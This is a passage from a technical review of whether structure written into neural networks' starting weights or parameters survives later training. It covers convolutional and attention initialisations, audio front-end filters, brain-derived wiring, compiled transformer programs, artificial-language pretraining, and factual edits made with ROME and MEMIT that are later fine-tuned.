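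d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, converted whole networks in this way. Before the conversion, locality and weight sharing are hard constraints, which training can't break. Afterwards they are only starting values, and gradient descent can change all 64 weights separately.

### Releasing the constraint

The researchers trained a small convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 150 epochs and saved copies along the way. They converted each copy into a fully connected network and trained it for another 100 epochs without the convolutional constraint. The convolutional network reached a test accuracy of about 72 per cent. For a fully connected network with random starting weights, the paper gives two figures, 55 and 57.5 per cent.

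Copies released before any training reached 62.5 per cent. Their filters still had random values, so the gain of at least five points came from the inserted structure alone. Copies released after about 20 epochs did best, outperforming the convolutional network. Those released near the end performed about as well as that network, because they had almost no training error left. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the constraint helps mainly early in training.

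To measure how much locality remained, they compared the weights outside the original patches with all the weights:

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert \theta_{\text{off-local}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}.$$

This ratio is zero at release. After training, it was highest for the earliest releases but never exceeded 8 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent in the network with random starting weights. The weights inside the patches hardly changed, so weight sharing also survived almost intact.

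The 97 per cent mostly reflects how many links lie outside the patches. If all weights have the same typical size, it implies about 16 outside links for every inside one. With that ratio, a typical outside weight at δ = 8 per cent is only about a fiftieth as large as an inside weight. But if 16 outside links push in the same direction, they contribute about a third as much as one inside link, much as small movements add up in lazy training.

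In an ablation test, these small outside weights were useless with the inside weights switched off, but using both gave much higher accuracy than the inside weights alone, provided the release had come early enough. The outside weights had learned faint silhouettes of whole objects, which supplemented the local filters. The convolutional structure therefore survived and stayed in use while training added to it.

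The training settings favoured survival. The main experiment used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 250 and no weight decay. These settings give a value of only 0.008 on the noise clock of Das and colleagues, in the range where their networks depended most on their starting weights. However, the accuracy results were similar with Adam, and with a larger network on a harder set of photographs. Weight decay might help preserve locality, because every outside link starts at zero, but it would also shrink the filters.

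Ordinary training rarely finds such solutions by itself. Neyshabur's *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) starts from this result and looks for training methods that get a fully connected network to learn local filters instead of having them inserted.

### Gates that close in the upper layers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches. For each patch, every attention head computes a weighted average over all the patches. The weights depend on what the patches contain, and the design has no built-in preference for neighbouring patches.

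d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, added a second set of attention weights that depend only on position. Each head has a preferred offset Δ, such as "one patch up and one to the left", and gives a patch at offset δ the score $-\alpha\lVert\delta - \Delta\rVert^2$. With nine heads and nine different offsets, the layer starts out like a 3 × 3 convolution. A trainable number λ for each head sets the mixture:

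$$A = (1 - \sigma(\lambda))\,A_{\text{content}} + \sigma(\lambda)\,A_{\text{position}}.$$

Every λ started at 1, which gives position a share of 73 per cent. A larger value would have copied a convolution more closely, but the gate might have saturated and stayed near its starting value, because its gradient factor falls from 0.197 at λ = 1 to 0.000045 at λ = 10. An earlier version had no gates, and its position scores were so large that content had little effect. It learned faster at first but ended up less accurate because too much of the inserted structure survived training.

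After 300 epochs on the ImageNet photographs, the average share of attention based on position had fallen in all ten layers that had gates. In layers 6 to 10 it was practically zero. In layers 1 to 5, some heads still relied heavily on position. In the second layer, some of these heads remained sharply local, while others now attended to a wider area. The gates work as a built-in ablation test, because a gate at zero shows that the head no longer uses its positional weights.

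Local attention in the lower layers isn't proof that the inserted structure survived there, however. An ordinary vision transformer with random starting weights also became more local in its first few epochs, and its lower layers stayed that way. ConViT's attention was still the more local of the two at the end, which d'Ascoli and colleagues take as a trace of the start. But the two networks also have different kinds of layer. Their ablation study helps to separate the two influences (test accuracy in per cent):

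| Network | All training images | 10% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| ConViT | 82.2 | 59.7 |
| Same layers and gates, no convolutional start | 81.4 | 56.9 |
| Convolutional start, attention layers frozen | 78.6 | 54.3 |
| No convolutional start, attention layers frozen | 73.7 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 79.1 | 47.8 |

On the full data set, the convolutional start accounts for only 0.8 points of ConViT's 3.1-point accuracy advantage over the ordinary transformer, and the new type of layer accounts for the rest. With a tenth of the images, the convolutional start adds 2.8 points, so it helps more when examples are scarce. Freezing the attention layers preserved the convolutional structure perfectly but lowered accuracy on the full data set by 3.6 points, partly because it also stopped the content-based attention from learning.

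*Making Transformers Logical* (2026) translates convolution filters into masks on the attention scores and shows the masks in each layer after training. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) compares two training protocols on otherwise identical small transformers to test whether data augmentation and softened labels are associated with locality when nobody has inserted it.

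### Audio filters that hardly move

Speech recognisers traditionally begin with a fixed bank of filters, each passing a narrow band of frequencies. Engineers usually space the bands on the mel scale, which follows human hearing and is finer at low pitches. LEAF, a trainable replacement, starts from the same bands but lets gradient descent adjust each filter's centre and width. Several groups noticed that the filters barely changed during training.

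*Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* (Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte, 2023) tested whether the mel scale was already right by starting 40 filters in four ways: on the mel scale, on the similar bark scale, at equal spacing, and at random. The tasks were detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species. The paper measured how far the filters moved by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical filters and 1 for filters that don't overlap. If a filter only shifts, a distance of 0.07 means it moved by about a sixth of its width, and 0.51 means about 1.3 widths, where a width is one standard deviation. The speech score below is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

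| Starting filters | Speech: distance moved | Speech: score if frozen / trained | Birds: distance moved | Birds: % correct if frozen / trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spacing | 0.07 | 0.839 / 0.858 | 0.43 | 71.6 / 73.4 |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.778 / 0.840 | 0.22 | 71.4 / 71.8 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.816 / 0.846 | 0.30 | 70.8 / 71.6 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.765 / 0.759 | 0.51 | 68.1 / 71.5 |

On speech, even the random filters stayed close to where they started, although they ended about ten points below the equally spaced ones. Better filters therefore existed, and training did not find them. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the optimisation is at fault, since a working method would have brought all four starts to similar performance. The mel filters weren't the best start even for speech. (A conventional fixed mel spectrogram scored 0.881, higher than any of the trainable versions.)

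The bird results are less clear. The random filters moved towards equal spacing and performed almost as well as the mel filters. The remaining differences are small enough that the rest of the network may be compensating for imperfect filters. If so, changing the filters would barely affect the loss, and training would move them very little.

### How a filter gets stuck in the wrong place

The slope of the loss with respect to a filter's centre is close to zero at the best position, but it can also be close to zero far away from it. Suppose that a filter has centre c and width s, so that its response to a tone of frequency f is

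$$r = e^{-(f-c)^2 / 2s^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial c} = \frac{f-c}{s^2}\,r.$$

If the useful tone lies one width s from the filter's centre, the slope is about 0.61/s. At four widths it is about 0.0013/s, roughly 450 times smaller, so the filters farthest from the useful tone receive almost no training signal to move towards it.

Anderson and colleagues used Adam, which scales up small gradients, so a weak signal that always pointed the same way would still have moved the filters. At their initial learning rate of 0.001, a hundred such steps could move a centre by about a tenth of its full range. A more likely obstacle is that sounds within the filter's own band pull it in a different direction in each batch and drown out the weak signal from further away. Anderson and colleagues did not measure the gradients or determine the cause.

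*What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (2024) compared trained and untrained filters on three tasks and found that only the later compression stage had learned anything. It suggests the more favourable interpretation, that the initial filters "may be optimal". Anderson and colleagues' results count against this as a general explanation, because one of the four initial filter banks they tested scored much worse, so the four can't all be optimal. The idea has still influenced practice, and most of the designs compared in *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025) keep the filters fixed and train only the compression.

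Filters sometimes move during training, though. *Adaptive Representations of Sound for Automatic Insect Recognition* (2023) reports that many LEAF filters shifted and changed order when trained on insect sounds. Training the filters alone worked about as well as training everything, while training only the compression did worse than a fixed mel filter bank. The value of a mel start depends on the training objective. In *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022), mel starts beat random ones when the network learned from labelled sounds, but the trend reversed when it learned without labels.

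### Starting weights from a mouse's brain

Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, built recurrent networks from measurements of a mouse's visual cortex. The wiring and the positions of the neurons entered through penalties during training. The starting weights came from the neurons' activity:

$$W_{\text{bio}} = W_{\text{random}} \odot \text{Corr} \odot \text{STTC}.$$

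The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the last two matrices measure how strongly each pair of neurons was active together. Each of the 312 neurons became one unit. The networks then learned three simple decision tasks, with 20 runs per design. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, for networks that all used the real neuron positions and the same type of penalty:

| Starting weights | Choosing a direction | Judging noisy motion | Respond or hold back |
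|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.8 | 81.2 | 93.9 |
| From mouse activity | 91.7 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| From mouse activity, permuted | 95.0 | 86.6 | 95.1 |
| Same distribution, values redrawn | 65.1 | about 50 | about 50 |

The important control is the permuted weights, which have the same values as the mouse-based weights but in different places. They worked equally well. Taken alone, this result suggests that the networks did not benefit from information about which neurons had been active together. But the advantage vanished when Shakiba and colleagues drew new values from the same distribution, which suggests that the arrangement did matter.

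These two results are hard to reconcile. The matrix has about 97,000 entries, and a minimum value keeps the weights away from zero, so shuffling all the entries should produce almost the same kind of matrix as redrawing them from their own distribution. One possible explanation is that the permutation only renamed the neurons, moving whole rows and columns together. That would separate the weights from the neurons' positions but leave the network's internal pattern intact, just as swapping two hidden units doesn't change what a network computes. The purpose given in the paper's methods section fits this explanation, but a table describes the permutation as disrupting the assignment across pairs of neurons, and neither gives the exact procedure.

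If the permutation was only a renaming, it left the content intact. The redrawn weights would then be the real control, and that comparison favours the mouse data unless the redrawn weights also differed in overall scale. Dehghani, one of the study's authors, accepts both results in a post, *Cortical Machinery as a Design Principle for RNNs* (2026). He thinks part of the benefit comes from the weights' statistics, but that matching their distribution isn't enough.

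Neither control tests whether the mouse pattern survived training. Shakiba and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved from their starting values, and their penalties pushed the weights towards zero throughout training. The pattern could have helped early on and then disappeared.

### Why a claim of survival needs a scrambled start

Informed starting weights usually differ from default ones in size, sign and number of zeros as well as in content, and any of these differences can make training easier. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) found that vision transformers reached higher accuracy on ImageNet from a start chosen only for its good numerical behaviour than from a "mimetic" start, which imitates patterns seen in trained transformers. A better result therefore doesn't show that a network used the knowledge in its starting weights. Scrambling the informed weights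 destroys their content but keeps their other properties, so any difference in results between the informed and scrambled starts must come from the content.

Whether real brain wiring outperforms scrambled wiring depends on what the scrambling preserves. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an earlier test of networks wired like the part of a fly's brain that tracks its heading. When the task was to remember a heading, the real wiring beat 29 of 30 random rewirings, and 24 of 30 when the rewiring kept each neuron's number of connections. Scrambled wiring would do at least that well by chance in about 6 per cent of tests of the first kind and 23 per cent of the second, so neither result is conclusive. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), the real wiring's advantage disappeared against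 the stricter kind of rewiring, which keeps each neuron's number of connections.

To test whether an inserted pattern survives, the comparison has to continue to the end of training. This means training from both the real and the scrambled start, then measuring how much of each pattern remains and whether the output depends on it. If the scrambled pattern lasts just as well, its persistence is a property of the training method, as the random speech filters suggest. If the real pattern also appears in networks that started without it, as locality did in the ordinary vision transformer, the data may have produced it. The 2019 convolution experiment lacks a scrambled control. Connecting each unit to a few scattered pixels, instead of a compact patch, would have shown whether the links had to be local or only few in number.

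Both versions also need the same training and the same stopping rule. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) retrained a model of the fly's visual system with its real wiring and with a mirrored copy. During the longer retraining, the real network's error rose from 5.14 to 5.61, while the mirrored network's ended at 5.29. The mirrored wiring therefore looked better at the final checkpoint, but it came last when the researchers compared each network at its best point on validation data.

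## Algorithms and grammar put into transformers

Image filters and brain wiring determine which inputs a network combines, but transformers can also start with a complete procedure, such as a method for adding numbers, or with skills from an artificial language whose rules the designer knows exactly.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds something to these lists. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and a small ordinary network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's list separately. If X holds the lists, one row per token, a head computes

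$$A(X) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right) X W_V.$$

The query and key weights $W_Q$ and $W_K$ give each pair of tokens a score, scaled according to $d$, the number of query dimensions. The softmax turns each token's scores into shares that sum to 1. The token then receives an average of the values $XW_V$, weighted by those shares. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

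### A program compiled into weights

In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Lindner and colleagues then wrote *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights.

Suppose the task is to check whether every bracket in a text has a partner, and brackets of different kinds may cross, as in "[(])". For each kind, the program counts the opening brackets so far and subtracts the closing ones. The text is correct if no difference ever falls below zero and all end at zero.

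| After the token | [ | ( | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square brackets still open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round brackets still open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything closed? | no | no | no | yes |

Attention produces averages, so a head can count brackets only indirectly, by giving equal shares of its attention to a marker at the start of the text and to every "[" so far. After n brackets the marker's share is 1/(n + 1), so a half means one bracket and a third means two. An MLP converts the share into the count with a lookup table, and later layers subtract and compare counts. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that the compiler mainly turns pairings of tokens into attention matrices, and functions with finitely many inputs into lookup tables. Each variable has its own places in a token's list of numbers, one for every possible value, so a person can read the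 whole calculation from the numbers.

Lindner and colleagues built the Tracr compiler to test tools for interpreting networks, and they don't expect anyone to compile a full language model with it. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned compiled programs on a different task and often found the old skill intact beneath a wrapper. Nobody seems to have published the simpler test of continuing ordinary training on the program's own task and then checking every variable, though Abudy and colleagues came close with recurrent networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection that could be used for this test. It contains 86 programs with compiled transformers that its makers consider more realistic than Tracr's.

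### Programs inside language models

A compiled transformer can only run its program. In the preprint *A CPU Inside an LLM*, the independent researcher Sah (2026) adds exact arithmetic to language models that already write English. Sah widens the models and calculates the weights for the new part without training. On 1,200 six-digit problems, two models of three and four billion parameters reached 99.2 and 100 per cent accuracy. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples, by training a small set of added weights, gave 42 and 62 per cent.

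Sah's tests cover arithmetic, ordinary language and false triggers, but not further training, though the circuit's design allows a guess about its effects. When a unit in the circuit should be off, it receives an input of about −307, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its output to exactly zero. No gradient then passes through the unit, so fine-tuning on ordinary text could change its weights only through weight decay. Fine-tuning on sums would switch the units on, and gradients could then change their weights.

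Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, used training to put the program in. They compiled three programs, then trained GPT-2-large, an older language model, to reproduce the compiled transformers' internal numbers. The loss had three equally weighted parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{program}} + L_{\text{text}}.$$

The first part of the training objective rewards correct answers. The second compares the compiled transformer's activations, layer by layer, with a linear projection of GPT-2's. The third penalizes changes to the model's output on ordinary text, like the "internal teacher" of Tresp and colleagues, and it kept predictions on unrelated text almost unchanged. During training, the activations outside the program's part were also swapped with those from another example, which pushed the model to solve the task through the program's variables.

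The procedure was readable afterwards. For "[(])", the projection recovered the counts in the table above from numbers that had looked meaningless. There is also some evidence that the model used these counts, because noise in the directions that hold the answer did more damage than noise in random directions. But Vergara-Browne and Soto report this test only for brackets, and they added noise to the program's final variables, so it doesn't show that the answer depended on the intermediate counts.

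Accuracy is where the inserted procedure falls short. The compiled program solves every case in this table, whereas the model trained to imitate it often fails (per cent correct):

| Test | With the program | Fine-tuning without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, ordinary examples | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Brackets, last one missing | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| Addition, ordinary examples | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| Addition with carries throughout, such as 299 + 1 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
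| Counting x among x's and y's | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Counting x when there are only x's | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Counting x among x's and z's | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Replacing y with z cut accuracy from 99 to 5 per cent, though the change shouldn't affect anything that counts x's. Only the bracket program made the model clearly more reliable on unfamiliar input. For addition and counting, the model had learned to reproduce the program's variables on familiar examples without learning the program itself. Vergara-Browne and Soto did not train the models further after insertion, so it is unknown how long even this partial version would last without the second part of the loss.

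### Training from a hand-set attention pattern

*Making Transformers Logical* comes closer to the missing experiment, although it inserts only an attention pattern and leaves the rest of the procedure to training. In its simplest task, the network must multiply two inputs, each 1 or −1. The training data omit the case where both are −1. In the other three cases, the product equals $x_0 + x_1 - 1$, so a network can fit the training data perfectly by computing this sum. In the omitted case, the sum gives −3 instead of the correct answer, 1.

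The study inserted the same pattern in two ways. One was to choose query and key weights that produce it. The other was to add a trainable mask M to the scores, which become

$$\frac{XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}}{\sqrt d} + \log \sigma(M).$$

Both networks began with nearly the same attention, and ordinary training could then change all the weights. Accuracies are percentages on cases missing from the training data, averaged over five runs. The two query-key columns differ in the method used to find the weights.

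| Task | Ordinary start | Query-key start, first method | Query-key start, second method | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Majority of three inputs | 60 | 64 | 70 | 100 |
| Sum of fifteen triple products | 4 | 59 | 0.2 | 99 |

The pattern drifted away during training when it was written into the query and key weights, but stayed much closer to its original form in the mask. A mask entry depends only on position, while the query and key weights also have to represent what the tokens contain, so learning the task disturbs any pattern in them. Saturation also helps preserve the mask, because the gradient of a mask entry m contains the factor σ(−m), which is small for a strongly encouraged connection. The study presents this mechanism as consistent with its results, but not proven. The 59 per cent in the last row has a standard deviation of 41 points,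 so in some runs starting with the pattern in the query and key weights did change what the network learned.

This experiment has the kind of control that the mouse study lacked. Random masks with the same number of trainable values didn't consistently help, so the benefit depended on the specific pattern. But keeping the pattern did not guarantee that the network would learn the rule, because the mask determines which inputs the network combines but not whether it multiplies them. When the researchers froze the mask in the product task, average accuracy on the missing case was 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 44.7, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

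### Brackets before English

The other route is to train the transformer on an artificial language with known rules, rather than set any weights by hand, and then use the resulting weights as the starting point for ordinary training. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tried several such languages before training on English web text. Their main model had 160 million parameters and trained on about 665 million tokens of English. The table gives the results for each artificial language at the best first-stage length they found. Lower is better for both losses.

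| First stage | Loss on English | Grammar test (% correct) | Loss on repeated word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0 | 3.393 |
| Additional English | 3.754 | 71.0 | 3.354 |
| Nested brackets of many kinds | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| Brackets that may cross | 3.741 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| Strings repeated once | 3.792 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2 | 3.409 |

The grammar test contains pairs such as "Diane watched Alan" and "Diane screamed Alan", and a model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The gain of 0.8 points from crossing brackets is about as large as the variation between runs. The effect on loss is better supported. A model with a billion parameters, trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on English, took 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the same loss as with 1.63 billion tokens of English alone, a third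 fewer. Artificial text that matched the brackets' short-range statistics but not their rules helped less, so the rules mattered too. The loss on English rose again when training on brackets went on beyond its best length.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the model still used what it had learned from brackets after training on English. They first identified the half of the bracket-trained model's attention heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off the other half, replacing each head's output with its average. The remaining model predicted English and judged grammar significantly better than models that kept a random half. Keeping only the heads that had mattered least for brackets gave poor results. The full model still did best, so it also used heads outside the selected half for English.

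The heads that formed during training on brackets therefore remained important. It is less certain that they still matched brackets, because all the evaluations after the second stage used English. A head could stay important while its function changed, much as a KBANN unit could still concern the minus-10 region without following the expert's rule.

The training was also fairly short. At the learning rates and weight decay that Hu and colleagues list, a weight that received no gradient from the English text would keep about three quarters of its size in the smaller model and half in the larger one. If the larger model were trained ten times as long with the same settings, about a thousandth would remain. Long-term survival would then depend on whether the heads stay useful for predicting English.

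Later studies also suggest that the attention weights carry most of the benefit. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) kept only some of the weights from the first stage and reinitialized the rest. For one pair of tasks, transferring the attention weights alone beat transferring everything by 80 percentage points. For reversed addition, however, the MLPs carried the benefit. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trained models on patterns from grids of cells that follow simple update rules. Attention again mattered most, and keeping the MLP weights made learning from web text worse. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), which tested predictions about molecules, transferring only the attention weights from bracket training worked at least as well as transferring all the weights.

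### Starting weights that favour simple languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths wanted to insert a preference instead of a procedure. The preference comes from a Bayesian prior, which assigns a probability to every possible language before the learner sees any examples. Their prior favours languages with short descriptions, such as "one or more copies of AB".

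To transfer it, they repeatedly drew a language ℓ from the prior, trained a copy of the network on a few of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original's weights so that the next copy would learn better. With a single training step, the aim is to find starting weights θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\left[L^{\text{test}}_{\ell}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L^{\text{train}}_{\ell}(\theta)\big)\right].$$

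The method worked less well in transformers, so the main results are for LSTMs. On 56 new artificial languages, the LSTM needed almost as few examples as a Bayesian program, while the same network with ordinary initialization needed about ten times as many as that program.

They then trained the networks on up to 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is 20 if the network is as uncertain as in a choice between 20 equally likely words. For a small network with one thirty-second of the text, the special start lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. For their largest network, it lowered perplexity from 23.4 to 22.7 with half the text, and only from 19.75 to 19.67 with all of it. But large networks also gained almost nothing when they had very little text, perhaps because they needed more English to adapt weights tuned to tiny artificial vocabularies.

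After training on the full 8.5 million words, the network that started with the prior was still usually better than the comparison network at deeply repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". When McCoy and Griffiths left the items on repetition out of one set of sentence pairs, the two networks scored almost the same, at 73.3 and 73.2 per cent. The lasting effect was thus mostly on repetition, a pattern that the prior had contained.

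*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a real prior would influence learning throughout, whereas McCoy and Griffiths's affects only the starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the artificial data. When Well and colleagues continued to 55, the networks overfitted their few examples and the loss on new strings rose. The comment concludes that the networks retained "no meaningful prior". The results show that nothing protected the preference built into the starting weights, but overfitting alone can't show that it had vanished. Testing that would require comparing these networks with ordinary ones after equally long training.

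Their counting test is harder to dismiss. After training on 1,000 strings of the form $a^nb^n$, the network had a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which covers the 25 most common strings. It predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38, which is well beyond the longest training string (n = 16) but shows that it hadn't learned to count for every n.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) proposes another interpretation, that the starting weights contain useful mechanisms, such as counters, and no preference for simplicity. If so, these LSTMs and the bracket-trained transformers both kept a component that later training could reuse. As in the earlier counting experiments, an approximate counter is enough for short training strings, so such a component can stay useful through later training without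 becoming an exact algorithm.

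## Facts edited into language models and then fine-tuned

Besides adding general skills such as counting and bracket matching, designers also want to change single facts in a language model, for instance when an answer is out of date. Knowledge editing calculates a small change to chosen weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. Among techniques for current language models, it is the closest to KBANN, because the designer decides what to insert and knows which weights hold it. Developers routinely fine-tune models for new tasks, so they are likely to train an edited model further on data unrelated to the edit.

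### Writing one fact into a layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves a fact such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring only the state in layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of the effect at such middle-layer states came through the MLPs.

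Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a store of key-value pairs. The earlier part of the MLP turns the subject into a list of numbers k, the key. The matrix W turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which carries what the layer contributes about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first records the subject's key $k_*$, averaged over several texts that end in its name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally it calculates the new matrix directly:

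$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ confirms that the new matrix maps $k_*$ to exactly $v_*$.

In a small example, each key has two numbers and the value is a single number, positive for Seattle and negative for Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), another Seattle landmark has (0, 1), and W = (2, 2), so both get the value 2. If C is the identity matrix and the new value for the Space Needle is −2, the formula gives $\hat W$ = (−2, 2). The Space Needle now gets −2, which means Paris, and the other landmark still gets 2, which means Seattle.

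MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference: ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together. Its change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

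where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, R holds the differences between the wanted and current values, and $C_0$ expresses how much the old pairs count. If $C_0$ is c times the identity matrix in the miniature layer, the Space Needle's value becomes (2c − 2)/(c + 1). This is a weighted average of the old value and the new one, like the resting point under a weight penalty. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, numbers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. After 10,000 edits GPT-J gave the wanted answer to 96.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 21.0 per cent when ROME made the same edits one after another. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that repeated rounds of MEMIT also cause drift in unrelated behaviour, so edits can do damage before any fine-tuning begins.

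### How many edits survive

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited four models of up to eight billion parameters and then fine-tuned them, mostly on multiple-choice questions about common sense. They made the edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions that existing keys hardly use, and MEND uses a second network, trained in advance, to calculate the change.

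Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small matrix that the model adds to each chosen weight matrix. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked on zsRE, a set of factual questions, where success requires the model to produce the new answer itself:

| Model and editing method | 1,000 edits: before | LoRA | Full | 10,000 edits: before | LoRA | Full |
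|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 | 62.6 | 20.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 | 62.3 | 25.8 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 | 84.3 | 46.0 | 24.4 |

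MEND's edits decayed too. In Llama 3.1, success on 1,000 edits fell from 82 to 63 per cent under DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning does more damage, because it lowered edit success by 38 per cent on average, compared with 29 to 30 per cent for the low-rank methods. But the ranking depended on the model. Full fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the successful edits in Llama 2 but less than a twentieth in GPT-J, where LoRA was more destructive. Differences in learning rate or length of training could produce this pattern, so the table doesn't establish which kind of fine-tuning is safer for edits.

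A score of 20 to 25 per cent may mean that none of the edits survived. Many zsRE answers are true, so a model can get them right without being edited. In the two papers by Meng and colleagues, the unedited GPT-2 XL got 22 per cent right and the unedited GPT-J 26 per cent. If Cheng and colleagues' questions were about as easy, fine-tuning wiped out practically all the AlphaEdit edits in GPT-2 XL in the worst cases.

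LoRA doesn't change the edited weights, so in those columns every edit remains exactly as inserted. The matrices it adds still affect the output, just as the trained weight u cancelled an intact rule in the earlier example of freezing. Removing these matrices would restore the effect of every edit, provided nobody had merged them into the original weights.

The paper also measures decay as the share of successful edits that fine-tuning undid, but this measure is hard to use. For 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J on a second data set, CounterFact, the paper reports a share of 22 per cent after LoRA. Yet the success rate after fine-tuning was still above 94 per cent, so fewer than 6 per cent of the edits can have been undone.

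Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts the model had learned in its original training. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned the model on four kinds of data. They excluded any fine-tuning passage that contained a content word from the questions or their true answers, so the new data was unlikely to contradict an edit. Editing lowered the model's recall of 100 unedited facts from 100 per cent to about 80 per cent, where it stayed after fine-tuning. The model generally retained edited facts less well, though the gap depended on the editing method and the fine-tuning data.

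One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. These are the probabilities during fine-tuning on ordinary web text:

| Stage | Apple | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | not in the top three | Microsoft, 0.26 |
| After the edit | 0.99 | Apple, 0.99 |
| After 0.4 passes through the data | 0.30 | Apple, 0.30 |
| After 0.8 passes | 0.13 | Intel, 0.18 |
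| After 2 passes | not in the top three | Intel, 0.25 |

Genuine answers survived fine-tuning better than edited ones, even though the edited ones started with an average probability above 99 per cent and the genuine ones at around 60. The old answer didn't return when an edit was lost, so fine-tuning can remove a malicious edit without restoring the truth. Cheng and colleagues likewise report a case in which an edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia" and the fine-tuned model answered "London".

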